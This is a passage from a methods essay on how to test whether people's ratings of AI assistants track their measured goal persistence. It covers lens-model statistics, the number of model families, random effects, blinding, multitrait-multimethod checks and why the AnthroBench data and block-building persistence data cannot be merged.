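Post-training made *G* more negative in several models. Gemma 3 12B, for instance, ended at −0.58, whereas most base models were between −0.28 and −0.04. It had learned to treat long words and adjectives as signs of AI, but in these messages the students used them more often. In OLMo 2, however, *G* rose to 0.37 after fine-tuning on dialogues. Such differences are a reason not to draw conclusions from one or two model families.

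The same analysis shows why regressions need testing on new cases. The cues' correlation with authorship was 0.56 in the messages used to fit the weights but 0.40 in messages held back. Overfitting gets worse with fewer cases. A regression with as many cues as systems can fit the data perfectly even if no cue is valid, so a study of 30 systems should choose a few cues in advance.

How observers encounter a system can also affect *G*. In *The effect of improving task representativeness on capturing nurses' risk assessment judgements*, nurses judged patients' risk less accurately from physical simulations than from written cases, with lower *G* but the same consistency. Realism may have the opposite effect with chatbots. *GPT-4 is Judged More Human than Humans* found that people who only read a Turing-test transcript were less accurate than those who had questioned the system themselves. Observers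 should therefore see base and tuned models in the same format, and results from transcripts may not apply to live use.

### Why more raters cannot replace more systems

The correlation between ratings and persistence is calculated across systems, so its precision depends mainly on the number of systems. The table shows the approximate 95% confidence interval for an observed correlation of 0.6, assuming each system's average rating and persistence are known exactly.

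| Number of systems | 95% interval for a correlation of 0.6 |
|---|---|
| 8 | −0.18 to 0.92 |
| 30 | 0.31 to 0.79 |
| 100 | 0.46 to 0.71 |

With eight systems, the data fit anything from a weak negative relationship between ratings and behavioural scores to near-perfect agreement, even if 5,000 people rate each system. *Statistical power and optimal design in experiments* makes the general point that when a sample of people responds to a sample of items, adding people usually cannot bring the chance of detecting a real effect close to 100%.

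Comparisons of base and tuned models are just as limited by the number of model families. Suppose tuning changes raters' average error by different amounts in different families, with a standard deviation of 0.20. Data from five families give a standard error of at least 0.20/√5 = 0.09, whatever the number of raters. Forty families would reduce this minimum to 0.03. Ten sizes of one model don't count as ten families, because they share most of their training data and methods.

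A narrow sample of test problems can mislead a whole field. *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* reports that research on the "risky shift", the idea that groups make riskier decisions than individuals, relied almost entirely on one set of problems, which researchers later found to be highly unrepresentative. Repeating the experiment with new participants but the same problems could not have revealed this.

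The analysis has to reflect all these sources of variation. A suitable model for each rating is

rating = *a* + *b* × persistence + rater + system + transcript + error

where *a* is a constant and *b* measures how much ratings rise with measured persistence. The terms for rater, system and transcript are *random effects*, which treat the ones in the study as samples from larger populations. They allow for a generous rater, an assistant that seems more determined than it is, and a transcript that happens to contain a touching apology. Without them, the analysis would treat 20 ratings of one transcript as 20 independent pieces of evidence and make *b* look much too precise. *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (2012) observes that psychologists seldom take the sampling of their materials into account. The model should also let *b* vary between raters, because some follow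 persistence more closely than others.

Averaging all the ratings of each system before fitting the lens model would cancel out individual raters' inconsistencies, so *R*<sub>s</sub> and accuracy would usually rise. The result would describe the judgment of a crowd, but a user deciding whether to leave an assistant unsupervised has only one opinion. Karelaia and Hogarth excluded studies that used aggregated judgments. Researchers can instead fit the model to each rater separately and then average the results.

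Unreliable measures also lower accuracy. If the true correlation is 0.6, but the ratings have a reliability of 0.8 and the behavioural scores 0.5, the expected correlation is 0.6 × √(0.8 × 0.5) = 0.38. When Kaufmann and colleagues corrected earlier lens-model studies for measurement error and similar problems, the estimated components rose. A study of decoupling needs this correction for each group of systems. Otherwise, if a persistence test were less reliable for tuned models, observers would appear less accurate at judging those models.

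Raters must not know which model they are judging, since they may have opinions about its developer or have read about its abilities. *A moral Turing test* found that people's agreement with a moral judgment depended partly on whether they believed an AI had made it. Researchers should remove names from transcripts, including any mention the model makes of its own name, and ask raters at the end to guess which model they saw. If many guess correctly, the style has revealed the model's identity, and researchers should check whether those raters account for the results. The people who code the cues should not know the persistence scores.

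### Checking whether ratings concern goals or likeability

Even a large, blinded study could give misleading results if people rate assistants they like as more persistent. The psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed a check for this kind of problem in 1959, the *multitrait-multimethod* approach, in which researchers measure several traits, each by several methods. Measures of the same trait should agree even if the methods differ, and they should agree more closely than measures of different traits made by the same method.

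For assistants, one trait could be expected persistence, measured by a rating scale and by paid predictions. Another could be likeability, measured by a rating scale and by which assistant people choose to chat with again. These invented correlations across systems show what the check could reveal.

| Measures compared | If the persistence scale works | If it mostly records likeability |
|---|---|---|
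| Persistence scale and paid predictions | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Persistence scale and likeability scale | 0.30 | 0.85 |
| Persistence scale and choice of chat partner | 0.20 | 0.70 |

People's choice of chat partner is a useful check because it does not use a rating scale. If persistence ratings were closely related to likeability ratings but not to these choices, that relationship might come from the shared format, such as similarly worded items on one page.

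It would be reasonable for ratings of persistence and likeability to correlate somewhat, since people have reason to like an assistant that finishes its work. The researcher can test whether persistence ratings still predict measured persistence among assistants that people like equally. If they don't, a likeability scale would have predicted it just as well. Having people rate skill as well would show whether they mistake competence for persistence.

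Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge*, give an example of ratings that change together. Their study is also among the closest to having both kinds of measurement, because it compared ratings of a system with an audit of the same outputs. They showed 306 people translations from a fictional service, TransLingo, beside the original texts. Some were AI translations written to be easy to read, and others were versions the researchers had revised to be more faithful. The audit indicated that the revised versions preserved more of the original, both for simple stories and for difficult literary and philosophical prose.

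With the simple stories, participants rated the faithful versions higher on quality and the system higher on intelligence, trustworthiness and agency, meaning human-like capacities such as planning. With the difficult prose, the faithful versions had no reliable advantage in quality, and the other ratings followed a corresponding pattern. People may reasonably infer that a better translator is better at planning, or a good impression may have raised every rating. The study cannot separate these explanations because it measured people's opinions only with questionnaires. It also concerned a single supposed system, and the audit measured how much text the translations preserved, not whether a system keeps pursuing a goal.

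### Why existing datasets cannot simply be joined

Another approach, which would take fewer resources, is to combine a published study of how models talk with one of how they pursue goals. AnthroBench, the automated evaluation of human-like behaviour, and the block-building tests by Everitt and colleagues seem well suited to this, but they cover different models.

| Developer | Models in AnthroBench | Models in Everitt and colleagues |
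|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Gemini 2.0 Flash |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o (August 2024 version) | GPT-4o (November 2024 version), GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-3.5 Turbo |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku |
| Mistral AI | Mistral Large | – |

Only Gemini 1.5 Pro appears in both under the same name. Counting the two versions of GPT-4o as one model would give two shared systems, but a correlation between two points is always +1 or −1 unless they tie, so it would be uninformative. Arike and colleagues' investment-fund study also tested models called GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but its drift scores come from a different task and use a different scale.

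A complete overlap would not have solved the problem, because the four AnthroBench systems talk in much the same way. *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* found that all of them mostly built rapport with the user and used first-person pronouns. Such uniformity makes even a valid cue look weak, and a researcher could easily conclude that the cue is useless. If a cue has a validity of 0.6 among very different assistants, a standard formula for restricted range gives an expected validity of 0.18 in a sample where the cue varies only a quarter as much.

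The two studies also put models in different situations. AnthroBench deliberately used conversations rather than tasks with a product to deliver, and its simulated users talked about subjects such as friendship and career plans. Human-like behaviour was most frequent in the friendship conversations. A model that sounds warm in those conversations may be terse when it is stacking blocks, and only the cues that appear during the work matter to someone supervising it.

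Crowdworkers rated the assistants in 290 AnthroBench conversations for human-likeness, but not for how likely they were to pursue a goal. AnthroBench's larger experiment, with live users, covered only one model.

Both teams have published their code, so running both evaluations on one new set of systems would be more useful than merging the old results. The new set should include assistants that differ widely in how they talk, and researchers should label the cues in transcripts from the same tasks that produce the persistence scores.
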